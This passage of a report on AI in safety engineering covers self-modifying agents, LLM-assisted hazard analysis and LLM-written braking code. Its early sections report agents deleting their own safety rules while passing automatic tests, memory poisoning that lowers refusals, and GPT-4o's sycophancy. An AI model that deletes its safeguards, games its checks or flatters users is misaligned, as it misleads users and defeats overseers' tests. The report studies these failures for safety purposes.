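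Their results for all the tests they tried are more informative. The self-changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 tests (32%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). Only the changed agent failed in 514 tests, and only the unchanged one failed in 242, so self-improvement caused more failures than it prevented. These figures still come from a search for difficult tests, so they do not estimate the failure rate in ordinary use.

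A simple warning can undo some of the harm. When Shao and colleagues told their programming agent to treat memories as references and decide independently, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

### Keeping versions of the whole agent

An assessor can reproduce an agent's behaviour only if the version record includes its standing instructions, memory, tools and workflow as well as its language model. Shao and colleagues recommend an unalterable log of every change and clearly marked safe versions, but did not test this.

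*ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) keeps such a record of an agent's memory. It saves a copy of the entire memory each time the agent writes to it. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo something, and the system finds the version to restore. After a restoration, the agent should answer as if the later information had never arrived. ChronoMem did this better than agents merely told to ignore later information. The tests covered question answering and summaries, so they support the claim that versioned memory can restore what an agent knew, but they do not show that it restores safe behaviour.

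### Repeating the tests

Regular tests can detect the changes described above. Zhao and colleagues tested every 10 or 20 steps and saw attacks succeed more often, and Shao and colleagues' tests revealed the refund problem within ten rounds. A company with a plan approved in advance, like those for medical devices, could require such tests before an agent keeps a change.

Passing automatic tests may not be enough to show that an agent's changes to itself are safe. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents that edit their own instructions and keep an edit only if it passes an automatic test. One agent had notes containing other people's login details and four rules against misusing them. Two of the rules were each enough to prevent misuse on their own, so deleting one caused almost no measurable harm while the other remained.

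In one run, the test rejected any edit that caused new harm on its tasks, but it still accepted three deletions of rules. The final agent misused login details in 2.5% of runs with the original model, 57.5% with a weaker model, and at most 5% with two stronger models. The remaining rules were therefore adequate for some models but not for others, and a company that switched to a cheaper, weaker model without testing again would not have known that misuse had increased.

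Larger tests sometimes caused more agents to lose their protection. In a second environment, following a safety rule lowered the agent's success at its tasks. All six agents stayed protected when the test used 20 tasks, which was too few to detect a modest gain from deleting the rule, but all six lost their protection when it used 40 tasks and could detect the gain. Preventing edits to the safety rules solved the problem, as did testing the agent with each rule removed in turn. In most runs, though, a program was set up to propose the deletions, so the study shows what the tests allow rather than how often agents would delete their own safeguards.

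A larger sample also does not correct a biased test. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) simulated 3,000 series of proposed updates for each set of conditions. When the evaluator was much too optimistic, a simple acceptance rule led to harm in 2,997 of the 3,000 series, whether the sample size was 5,000 or 80,000. A stricter rule led to harm in none, but it recognised fewer good updates when samples were small. OpenAI's experience with user ratings suggests that such optimism is a realistic concern. However, the simulation cannot show that the stricter rule would work with real users.

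### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives a new version to a few users and expands access only if the results stay good. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. Limiting the update to 1% of them would have exposed about 5 million people to it and left the other 495 million with the old version.

OpenAI's A/B test was a small first stage, but it did not reveal the problem because it did not measure sycophancy. The full release then took two days, from 24 to 25 April. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. A slower release could have reduced the number of people affected, provided someone was measuring sycophancy. OpenAI's accounts do not estimate how much harm this would have prevented, so the case for a staged release rests mainly on exposing fewer people before a problem is found.

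Memory makes staging harder because a newly released agent has little experience, so a two-week trial could miss a problem that appears after two months of saved notes. Developers could extend the trial for some users, or test the new version on copies of agents that already have long histories.

### Undoing a change

OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update is the clearest evidence that rollback can work in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its sycophancy quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This worked because OpenAI had kept the old model and could replace the new one everywhere. The rollback could not undo decisions that people had already made on the updated model's advice.

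For an agent with fixed weights, restoring every other component should restore its original behaviour. *MemEvoBench* (2026) gives some support for this, since attack success fell substantially when the experimenters removed the memory. But deleting one bad note may not be enough. If the customer-service agent has used its note about refunds to write an automatic refund tool, the tool will keep working after the note is gone. Restoring the entire agent to an earlier date would remove both, along with everything useful it had learned since. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) cites a survey that found the strongest evidence for checking changes before adoption and containing local damage, and the weakest for repairing what later versions inherit.

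An agent's effects on outside systems are even harder to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that methods for undoing outside effects, such as payments and deletions, are rarer still. *ChronoMem* does not try to reverse these effects. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends identifying irreversible actions before an update goes live and controlling them more strictly. For example, an employee could approve each refund before the customer-service agent pays it.

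## Language models that help find hazards

Language models can also serve as engineering support by helping with hazard analysis, in which engineers work out early in a project how the system could cause harm. Engineers base the safety requirements, tests and safety case on this analysis. If an analysis done with a model's help misses a hazard, they may build a product with no protection against that hazard and never test for it.

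Language models are attractive for finding hazards because the work usually takes several expert workshops and rounds of review, while a model can write pages of plausible hazards in minutes. However, it is hard to tell which hazards the model has missed.

### How STPA works

Many of the experiments use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Older methods mostly trace chains of component failures. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) explains Leveson's argument that modern products are so complex that undetected design flaws have become a safety problem in themselves. STPA therefore also looks for commands that lead to harm even when every component works as designed.

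For automatic braking, the analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as injury and property damage. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that can lead to a loss. For example, the car might fail to brake enough for a pedestrian, or it might brake hard on an empty road.

Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The driver and the braking controller can both command the brakes, and the radar and camera send data to the controller. For each command, the analysts ask how it could be unsafe. The table shows four unsafe control actions for the brake command, adapted from an expert analysis that Qi, Zhao and colleagues used in their experiments for *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023).

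| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The controller does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the car's path |
| Given when it should not be | The controller commands hard braking when there is no risk of a collision |
| Wrong time | The controller commands braking too late to avoid the pedestrian |
| Wrong duration | The controller releases the brakes before the danger has passed |

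Finally, the analysts look for causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could happen. The missing command could result from a broken radar cable or from SMIRK's check for unfamiliar inputs, which rejected a road worker even though nothing had broken. The analysts then write requirements to prevent these scenarios.

### The first experiments with ChatGPT

In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) tested ChatGPT as a partner for a human analyst. They described three increasingly complex versions of a water heater and asked it 78 questions built from STPA's standard phrases. A typical question was whether switching the heater on too early could heat the water above 90°C. They then judged every word of the answers themselves.

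Fifty of the 78 answers (64%) contained something correct and useful, and 46 (59%) contained something incorrect. In one answer, ChatGPT wrongly claimed that the tank's inlet valve does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out. The share of incorrect words rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex, which was still far simpler than most industrial systems. The experiment could not show which hazards ChatGPT would have missed, because the questions already specified where to look.

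Qi and colleagues measured missed hazards by comparing ChatGPT's results with published expert analyses of an automatic braking system and a system for managing electricity demand. Two independent teams of experts validated the results. When asked for the whole analysis at once, ChatGPT found some new unsafe control actions but missed some on the experts' lists. It found all the listed actions and additional ones when the researchers asked for one step at a time. The best results came when experts checked each answer and used it to write the next question, but this also took the most time and skill.

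These results favour mixed teams, but some of the improvement may have come from the extra expert attention rather than from ChatGPT. Other people had written the expert lists for earlier publications, so no team worked on the same task for the same time without ChatGPT.

Qi and colleagues also tested different prompts on 38 commands in the electricity system. A prompt that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the proportion of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with a plain question. But it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general instruction to act as a safety expert.

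### Counting false and missed hazards

Two measures describe this trade-off. Suppose a model lists 60 hazards for a braking system, of which 45 are valid, and finds 40 of the 50 hazards that experts list.

- Precision is the share of the model's hazards that are valid: 45 ÷ 60 = 75%.
- Recall is the share of the experts' hazards that the model found: 40 ÷ 50 = 80%.

The model made 15 false suggestions and missed 10 hazards. An engineer can reject the false suggestions in five hours, at 20 minutes each. The missed hazards are not in the output for the reviewer to check. If nobody else thinks of them, the safety requirements, tests and safety case will not cover them.

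False hazards can still cause harm if reviewers accept them. For example, a team that accepts a false reason to brake may add a function that makes the vehicle brake unnecessarily. Neither measure accounts for severity, so recall is 80% whether the 10 missed hazards would cause minor damage or deaths.

The experts' list lacks five valid hazards that the model found. That makes at least 55 valid hazards, of which the experts found 91%. If the model found 80% of all valid hazards, as it did of the experts', its 45 valid hazards would put the total at about 56 (45 ÷ 0.8). Only about one hazard would then be missing from both lists.

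That estimate assumes the model and the experts miss hazards independently, but both may overlook the same unusual ones. If the system had 15 more hazards that neither could recognise, every number in the example would stay the same.

### Newer comparisons with experts

Models have generally done poorly when doing an analysis alone. In *Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a presentation at an MIT workshop, the presenters uploaded the STPA handbook and asked ChatGPT for the hazards of a telecommunications satellite. It listed component faults, such as a malfunction in the thermal control system, but no hazards in the form the handbook requires. Starting this way loses STPA's main advantage, because the analysis goes back to looking for broken parts. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini both showed a similar lack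 of systems thinking and failed to build on their answers to earlier steps.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, tested language models on a different method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, engineers go through a plant's piping diagram and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow were too high, too low or reversed. The researchers had GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini fill in worksheets for the same diagram, then compared these with a worksheet by experts.

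All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. Similarity is a poor test of safety analysis because "the valve fails open" and "the valve fails closed" differ by one word and can have opposite consequences. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but even if 37% of them were valid, only about 13 would be usable. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures, which depend on people following them.

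In the largest test, *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 cases from real industrial car safety projects and tested nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of them. Certified safety engineers wrote the reference answers. Two engineers reviewed each case. They agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior colleague settled the rest. Another language model graded the written answers against the references, and its grades closely matched those of certified engineers on a sample of 180.

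The models were good at identifying who was at risk, usually scoring above 0.9 out of 1. They were much worse at explaining how the dangerous event would develop in the given situation, with a best score of 0.20. In one example, the engineers described a car accelerating by itself on a downhill road toward a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the distance. However, the published summary of that scenario does not mention the slope, so the model may not have been given that information.

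The models also had to rate each risk. In cars, the integrity level (ASIL) depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. The best model scored 0.261 out of 1 for the ASIL on a measure that combines precision and recall and weights rare and common levels equally. The models were particularly poor at rating how well a driver could control the situation. For a person crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down, one model assumed the driver could hardly prevent a collision and assigned ASIL D instead of B.

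That mistake would lead to unnecessary work, but rating a hazard too low can leave people unprotected. With three worked examples as guidance, the models wrongly placed 14.9% of the cases rated ASIL A to C below ASIL A, where the standard requires no special safety measures. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share rose to 41.0%. An engineer reassured by a written explanation could therefore trust the worse rating.

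Every case in *SAFARI* gives the models the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody requested. The results therefore do not measure how many hazards the models would miss. Good results would have shown that the models could analyse a known malfunction in many situations, but not that they could discover a new one.

### Is human review enough?

Reviewers can remove the 15 false hazards in the example, but they can recover the 10 missing ones only if they keep looking for hazards themselves. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that a model's draft makes them less likely to keep looking, for four reasons. The draft influences which kinds of hazard they consider relevant. They spend their time checking what the draft contains. They doubt hazards that the model did not mention. Managers who have seen a draft produced in minutes also allow less time for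 the analysis.

Siddique turns this into a calculation. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and a model finds 65%. Siddique assumes that the four effects together leave a reviewer with about 10% of the normal ability to find what the model missed. The expected result is then

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

The engineer and the model together would find 68% of the hazards, fewer than the engineer would find alone. The table compares this with other ways of working.

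| Way of working | Hazards found, on Siddique's assumptions |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| The model writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| An engineer does the analysis and the model handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| An engineer does the analysis, then asks the model what is missing | 90% |

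Siddique chose these numbers rather than measuring them, so they illustrate the argument but are not evidence for it. The result depends mainly on how much of their ability reviewers keep when working from a draft. By the same formula, reviewing would beat working alone if they kept more than about 67%. Nobody has established whether the true figure is closer to 67% or 10%.

The 88% figure for separate work is also doubtful. With one engineer instead of three, Siddique's formula gives 84%, less than the engineer would find alone. That is impossible if the lists are simply combined, because adding the model's hazards cannot remove any of the engineer's.

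The evidence that people rely too much on automated advice comes mostly from work other than hazard analysis. Siddique cites research in which people using automated systems tended to monitor the output instead of doing their own analysis. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. Hazard analysis may well have the same problem, particularly for unusual hazards. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* warns that researchers may trust unsafe answers too much, but its 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 laboratory scenarios test only the models and not the people who use them.

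Engineers working without AI miss hazards too, which is a good reply to the case against AI drafts. The mixed teams in Qi and colleagues' study found unsafe control actions that were missing from the published expert analyses. Waymo's cars went into service with a rule about priority vehicles that could send them past a stopped school bus. A model might catch some such oversights, and the FAA hopes AI can offer "an additional perspective" on system risks. Diemert and Weber found that checking ChatGPT's explanations, including wrong ones, made them think more critically and led to new ideas. This is the opposite of the narrowing Siddique predicts, but the two researchers were studying the answers closely and had no project deadline.

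A fair comparison would therefore give similar engineers the same amount of time and only some of them a model's help. Siddique calls for controlled studies of this kind. A company could run a simpler test on its own reviewers by deleting ten known hazards from a finished analysis and presenting the rest as a model's draft. If the reviewers restored only one or two, the company would know that review was not enough to catch missing hazards.

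### Which ways of working the studies support

The best-supported practice is to work through the analysis in steps and have an engineer check each one before the next. Qi and colleagues got their most complete results this way. Kaya and colleagues observed a failure to build on earlier answers, which this practice addresses. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, also rejects single requests for a list of hazards, partly because the results are hard to trace. This is weaker support because the institute is describing its own tool.

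Engineers should also make their own list before they see the model's. If they have as much time as before, a model that only suggests additions to their finished list cannot make it less complete. The company can also see what the model contributed. Neither reason depends on Siddique's numbers. However, engineers under pressure to save time may rush their own list because they expect the model to fill the gaps.

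Software can make the search for hazards more systematic. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026) built an STPA tool that creates an empty entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action. The language model has to fill each entry with an unsafe control action or explain why none applies, so it cannot skip one unnoticed.

This makes the analysis only as complete as the control structure, which the model also writes. If a driverless taxi's control structure omitted the remote assistants, the tool would create no entry for an assistant who wrongly tells a car that a school bus has no active signals. Engineers should therefore draw the control structure themselves or check it especially carefully.

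Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. The hazards they found included unrecorded requests to the model, results credited to the wrong model version, and a manipulated system description that steers the analysis. In response, the tool records every request and the exact model version. It also blocks the final report while known errors remain, unless an engineer gives a written reason.

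The choice of model also affects the results. When the tool analysed its own design, a pair of strong models recovered 26 of the 29 safety principles the researchers had derived, while a weaker pair recovered 15. The tool's instructions included those principles, which made the test easier. Even so, a company that switches to a cheaper model should repeat its checks.

People should keep responsibility for the risk ratings. In *SAFARI*, a few simple rules based on facts such as vehicle speed and position rated severity and controllability better than most of the model set-ups did, though the best models beat the rules. Siddique cites separate research in which models were adequate at suggesting hazards but had difficulty with numerical risk assessment.

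Language models seem safer when they assist with paperwork. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, Seldon (2025) compared the models' work with that of experienced engineers and found them promising for documentation, traceability and passing on knowledge, but not for replacing expertise.

An assessor also needs to know whether the engineers or the model found each hazard, and when. The same hazard table can come from a thorough search by engineers or from a model's draft that somebody merely corrected. Tool qualification may not reveal the difference because, as Siddique points out, a model that writes a plausible but incomplete list has not malfunctioned in the usual sense. If the engineers keep a dated copy of their own list from before they used the model, the assessor can compare it with the final version.

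## Language models that write safety-critical code

Once engineers have turned hazards into requirements, a language model can write code to meet those requirements. Mistakes in code are easier to find than gaps in a list of hazards, because engineers can run the code and see what it does. TR 5469 would place a model that drafts braking code at usage level B1, since the finished function applies the brakes automatically, even though the model is used only during development.

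Companies have a strong financial reason to use language models to write safety-critical code. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a software verification tool, reports that certifying a complex avionics system at DAL A, the highest level, costs at least $25 million and typically takes five years or more. Developers at this level produce 3 to 12 lines of code a day. Most of that time presumably goes into the requirements, reviews and tests for each line, so writing the code faster saves little. For example, if drafting took a fifth of the effort, a model that drafted instantly could save at most that fifth. To save more, a company has to cut back on checking, and the standards' rules on tools then determine what it must prove.

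### How standards classify tools

Standards for safety-related software classify tools mainly by whether they can put an error into the product or can only fail to detect one that is already there. A compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, is in the first group, and a testing tool is in the second.

IEC 61508 divides software tools into three classes. A T1 tool, such as a plain text editor, generates nothing that contributes to the executable program. A T2 tool tests or checks the program, so it can miss a fault but cannot create one. A T3 tool, such as a compiler, produces output that contributes to the program. Developers need evidence that a T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, they need effective measures to control the failures that the tool's faults could cause in the product.

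Under ISO 26262, engineers assign a tool confidence level (TCL) based on two judgements. They first decide whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or leave one undetected. If it could do neither, the tool is at TCL1 and needs no qualification. Otherwise, they judge how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or detect the tool's error. High confidence gives TCL1, medium TCL2 and low TCL3. The same tool can therefore need no qualification in one project and the strictest qualification in another.

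DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, determines whether a tool needs qualification and at which level, and DO-330 describes how to qualify it. AdaCore, a supplier of software development tools, explains that DO-330 is not specific to any one industry, so each industry has to define its own criteria for using it. In aviation, engineers must qualify a tool if they use it to achieve a DO-178C objective without verifying its output, according to Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools. The table shows the five tool qualification levels (TQL), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

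| DO-178C criterion | DAL A | DAL B | DAL C | DAL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the tool's output is part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2: the tool could fail to detect an error, and its result also justifies reducing or dropping other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3: the tool could fail to detect an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

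At TQL-1, the tool's developers have to work about as rigorously as the developers of DAL A flight software. At TQL-5, the tool's users mainly have to state what they need it to do in their project and show by testing that it does so.

### One braking function and three ways to check it

Suppose a model drafts a braking function at the highest integrity level, which is ASIL D in a car and DAL A in an aircraft. The function must apply the brakes when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. To calculate the time to collision, it should divide the gap by the closing speed, but the model's code divides it by the vehicle's own speed.

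This mistake makes no difference if the obstacle is a parked car, because the two speeds are then equal. But if the vehicle travels at 20 metres per second toward another approaching at 10, they close at 30 metres per second, so braking should begin when they are 45 metres apart. The faulty function starts braking at 30 metres, half a second too late.

With full independent checking, an engineer who did not prompt the model reviews every line against the requirement. Other engineers write tests from the same requirement and include one with an oncoming vehicle, which fails and reveals the fault. Under DO-178C, the model needs no qualification because people have verified its output. Under ISO 26262, the model could introduce an error, but confidence in detecting it is high, so the result is TCL1. Under IEC 61508, the model is still class T3 because the class depends on what a tool produces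 rather than on who checks it. The reviews and tests would have to serve as the measures that control the model's faults.

The result is very different if the same model also writes the tests and nobody reviews either. A model that misreads the requirement may use the same wrong formula in the code and in the expected results, so every test passes. The tests therefore provide little independent evidence about the code. Under DO-178C, unverified output becomes part of the airborne software, which meets criterion 1 and requires TQL-1. Under ISO 26262, confidence in detecting the error is low, so the model is classified as TCL3. Having an engineer check the tests against the requirement would help, but at DAL A somebody still has to review the code.

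Alternatively, the company might use a second language model, instead of a human reviewer, to compare the code with the requirements. Because the checker reports no problems, the company also drops the separate review for faults such as arithmetic overflow and uninitialized variables. The checker could miss an error, and the company uses its result to justify skipping a review that the checker does not perform. That meets criterion 2, which means TQL-4 at DAL A. If the company kept the separate review, only criterion 3 would apply, and TQL-5 would be enough.

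| Who checks the code | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262, ASIL D | DO-178C, DAL A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other engineers review all of it and write the tests | T3 | TCL1, no qualification | No qualification |
| The same model writes the tests, and nobody reviews the code or tests | T3 for writing code, T2 for writing tests | TCL3 | TQL-1 |
| A second model's check replaces a required review | T2 for the checker | TCL3, or TCL2 if later tests would probably catch what it misses | TQL-4 for the checker, or TQL-5 if it replaces only the review it performs |

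The low levels for checkers are a weakness when the checker is a language model. They suit a conventional program that applies the same rule to every line, because a moderate number of test cases can show whether the rule works. A language model that finds 50 planted faults may still miss the 51st, and it may misinterpret the requirement in the same way as the model that wrote the code.

### Experiments on driving functions

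Researchers at Volvo Cars and Swedish universities have tested how well models write such functions. *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software* (Nouri, Andersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the system they built. An engineer describes a driving function in ordinary language and supplies traffic scenarios. The model writes a controller in Python, a simulator runs it in the scenarios, and a set of rules turns the outcome into a report for the model. The model revises its code, and the cycle repeats until the code passes every test or the model reaches a limit on attempts.

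The main test function changes lanes to avoid a collision when braking cannot prevent it. The researchers chose it over emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, which have so much public code that a model might simply reproduce an existing solution. The controller had to avoid collisions, stay on the road and change lanes only when a collision was imminent. Eleven experts at two carmakers assessed the system. It is designed to expose contradictions and ambiguities in a function's description early in a project, so the Python code is not meant for use in a car.

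Passing the final test is weaker evidence than it seems when the same scenarios were used to revise the code, just as it is when a medical company tests every update on the same patients. Engineers would get stronger evidence by running the finished code in new scenarios that were not used in the revisions.

For this reason, the group kept the test descriptions out of the prompts in a companion study. In *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles*, Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) had six models write code for four driving functions, running each combination of model and function 20 times. A program succeeded only if it fitted the existing software without manual changes and passed all the tests.

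One of the two simple functions had to brake when the car exceeded a certain speed. GPT-4 got this right in all 20 runs, and the other five models succeeded in 4 to 17 runs. For a lane change to the right, GPT-4 succeeded in 18 runs, and only DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral also had any success, in 2 cases. Newer models would probably do better, since the GPT-4 version dates from April 2024. Even 20 successes in 20 runs support only the claim that the model fails less than about one time in seven on that task.

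Some programs would have been reasonable solutions to a different problem, but the researchers counted them as failures because the code was allowed to control only the specified signal. Mistral twice wrote a program that reversed the car's speed instead of braking, and the DeepSeek models sometimes lowered the speed without applying the brakes. A test that checked only whether the car slowed down could have accepted these programs. In a real car, a program that takes over the wrong signal could interfere with another function.

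The tests for the two harder functions were well designed. In three tests, another vehicle cuts in and brakes, leaving 0.4 seconds to begin braking, less time than a skilled driver needs to react. In two more, a third vehicle blocks the escape lane. In the last two, there is nothing to avoid, so any braking or lane change is a mistake. A function that reacted to everything would fail, just as ghost braking would have failed SMIRK's tests.

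Weaker tests can miss a serious fault. *Automating Automotive Software Development* (2025) describes a case study in which GPT-4o helped produce an emergency braking function. In the test, a simulated car drives along a straight lane toward a vehicle stopped at a red light. The faulty function from the worked example would pass this test, because its formula is correct when the obstacle is stationary.

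The same work also shows a smaller role for the model, in which GPT-4o helps create a formal description of how signals pass through the software and a conventional generator turns that description into code. Engineers can automatically check the description for violations of fixed rules, and they could qualify the generator. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) reports a similar approach that goes from written requirements to a Simulink diagram and then to C, the language of much automotive software. An engineer may find a diagram easier to review than code, but the generator will reproduce any mistake the engineer overlooks.

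Models also write code that refers to signals the car does not have. Petrovic, Kroth and colleagues (2025) address this in *LLM-Empowered Event-Chain Driven Code Generation for ADAS in SDV systems* by searching a catalogue of the vehicle's real signals and adding the relevant ones to the prompt, along with the intended sequence of events from sensor to brake. In their early results for emergency braking, the model used valid signals and produced consistent code. These precautions limit which signals the code uses, but the faulty function uses the wrong signal from among the valid ones.

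### Automatic checking and repair

The driving experiments used Python and relatively few programs. *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code* (Sriram, Pradhan and Saha, 2026) tested models on 5,000 C coding tasks involving vulnerabilities relevant to embedded systems, the small computers inside products such as cars. Up to 46% of the programs did not compile, and up to 49% had security defects.

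The researchers then had the models repair the programs with the help of compiler messages, examples of earlier repairs, and two tools, CodeQL and KLEE. CodeQL is a static analysis tool that looks for known patterns of error, and KLEE searches for inputs that make a program fail.

| Model and measure | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B: programs with security defects | 49% | 19% |
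| CodeLlama 7B: errors found by CodeQL | 15,088 | 2,463 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B: programs that do not compile | 42% | 22% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B: programs with security defects | 35% | 15% |

Both models are small and old, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the best current models would produce. The improvement is more informative because it comes from ordinary tools that any developer can run, but it may be smaller than it looks. CodeQL both guided the repairs and counted the remaining errors, so a repair that hid an error from CodeQL would improve the score as much as one that removed it. The tools also don't check whether a car brakes when it should. They can detect a program that reads beyond the end of a list, but they would miss a wrong speed in the braking formula.

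### Code with a machine-checked proof

Formal verification, which researchers applied to the collision-avoidance networks, also works for ordinary code. Engineers write the specification as a contract, which states what a function may assume about its inputs and what it must guarantee about its output. For the braking function, with gap g and speed v, the contract might be:

the function commands braking exactly when g < 1.5 × v

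Suppose the model writes code that also brakes when the two sides are equal. The proof tool looks for values for which the code violates the contract, and finds g = 30 and v = 20. The model can use this counterexample to correct its code. Once no such values remain, the tool has proved that the function meets its contract. This proof is easier than one about a neural network because it doesn't involve the language model's weights.

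*ESBMC* notes that DO-178C has a supplement that recognises proofs as a partial substitute for structural testing. The proof tool would itself need qualification if engineers relied on its result without checking it. If they used the result to reduce testing at DAL A, the tool would probably fall under criterion 2 and need TQL-4. Qualifying a proof tool is far more realistic than qualifying the language model, because a proof tool is a conventional program with a defined task. But proof tools also make mistakes or have gaps. In one analysis, ESBMC found 23 violations that the closest comparable tool had missed.

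So far, models have produced plausible code more easily than code that can be proved correct. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes a set of tools, including a compiler, a static checker and the proof tool WP, that work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code. In a preliminary experiment, models wrote new versions of two automotive modules. For one module, the tools had verified the function of the engineers' version but could not verify the models' versions.

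A proof can fail even when the code is correct, because proof tools often need extra statements, such as what stays true each time a loop repeats. To a safety engineer, the code is still unproven, and the company must either add what is missing or return to testing. The experiment also showed that models could sometimes write code that fitted a module's interface without seeing its formal contract. Engineers still needed that contract to prove that the code behaved correctly at the interface.

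### A correct proof of the wrong specification

The braking contract above contains the same mistake as the model's code if v stands for the vehicle's own speed. The proof would still be valid, but the vehicle would brake half a second too late for the oncoming car. It would also brake when it should not. At 20 metres per second, 29 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second, it would brake because 29 is less than 1.5 × 20, even though a collision would be almost six seconds away.

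More proofs cannot reveal this mistake, because the code satisfies the contract. Somebody has to compare the contract with what the vehicle is supposed to do. Similarly, Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses because they followed a rule that was wrong for that situation.

A contract can also be correct but too weak. If it guarantees only that the function returns "brake" or "do not brake", a function that never brakes will satisfy it. Contradictory assumptions are worse. If a contract applies only when v is both above 50 and below 50, no input qualifies, and the tool can prove anything about the function's output.

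Small ambiguities matter more in a formal specification because a tool applies it as written, regardless of what the engineer meant. In their comparison of six models, Nouri and colleagues give the speed at which the car must brake as "10 m/s²", which is an acceleration. A human reader would assume metres per second was meant. An engineer who turned the sentence into a contract would have to decide whether to compare the limit with the car's speed or its acceleration, and the proof would be equally valid with either choice.

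The danger grows if a model writes the contract as well. In *AutoFraming* (2026), language models write frames, which state what memory a C function may change. A frame mostly describes how the code works, and a tool can check it against the code. A contract about braking has to express what people want the code to do. If a model derives that contract from faulty code, it may turn the fault into a requirement, and the proof will then show only that the code meets that requirement.

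Before relying on a contract, engineers can test it by damaging the code, for example by removing the brake command, and checking whether the proof fails. If the proof still succeeds, the contract is too weak. They can also work through a few cases by hand, such as a parked car, a slower car ahead and an oncoming car, and compare the contract's answer with the correct one. The last two cases would expose the mistake about speed. A contract is often much shorter than the code, so it takes less time to review carefully, but the reviewer needs to understand braking as well as logic.

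### Why language models are hard to qualify

A company that wanted to use generated code without checking it would have to qualify the model. Qualification assumes that a tool which passes its tests will behave the same way later. GPT-4 wrote a correct lane-change function in 18 of 20 runs from the same description. A qualification test that ran the task once would therefore have had a 90% chance of passing a tool that produced faulty code in one run out of ten.

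A supplier can also replace the model without notice, so earlier evidence about it may no longer apply. Even a version label may not identify the exact model. One of the open models in Nouri and colleagues' comparison was labelled "latest", which can refer to different weights over time, so the researchers also recorded an identification code for the exact copy.

A company can deal with both problems by running an open model on its own computers, keeping the weights fixed and choosing settings that always produce the same output for the same input. It would then have to forgo improvements or repeat the qualification for each new version. The output can also still be wrong. A request that leads to a mistake will lead to the same mistake every time, and a small change in wording may lead to a different one.

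A deeper problem is that no complete specification defines the correct code for every paragraph of English. A compiler's developers have the definition of the programming language, which specifies what each valid program means, so they can derive tests from it and explain what a pass shows. An engineer could write down the correct behaviour for each request to a language model, but the team would verify the code against that same requirement anyway.

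The usual routes to qualification are therefore of little use. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, ISO 26262 most strongly recommends validating the tool or developing it according to a safety standard. A company cannot develop a model to a safety standard after somebody else has trained it. To validate the model by testing, the company would have to verify a very large number of outputs. By the rule of three, showing that the model introduces a dangerous fault in fewer than one in 10,000 functions would mean checking about 30,000 functions and finding no such fault. The result would hold only for similar tasks.

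### Does verified code need a trusted author?

Supporters of generated code can argue that a language model's varying answers, changes over time and lack of a specification do not matter if engineers verify the output. People have the same limitations. Standards require them to be competent but do not qualify them as tools, because other people check their work.

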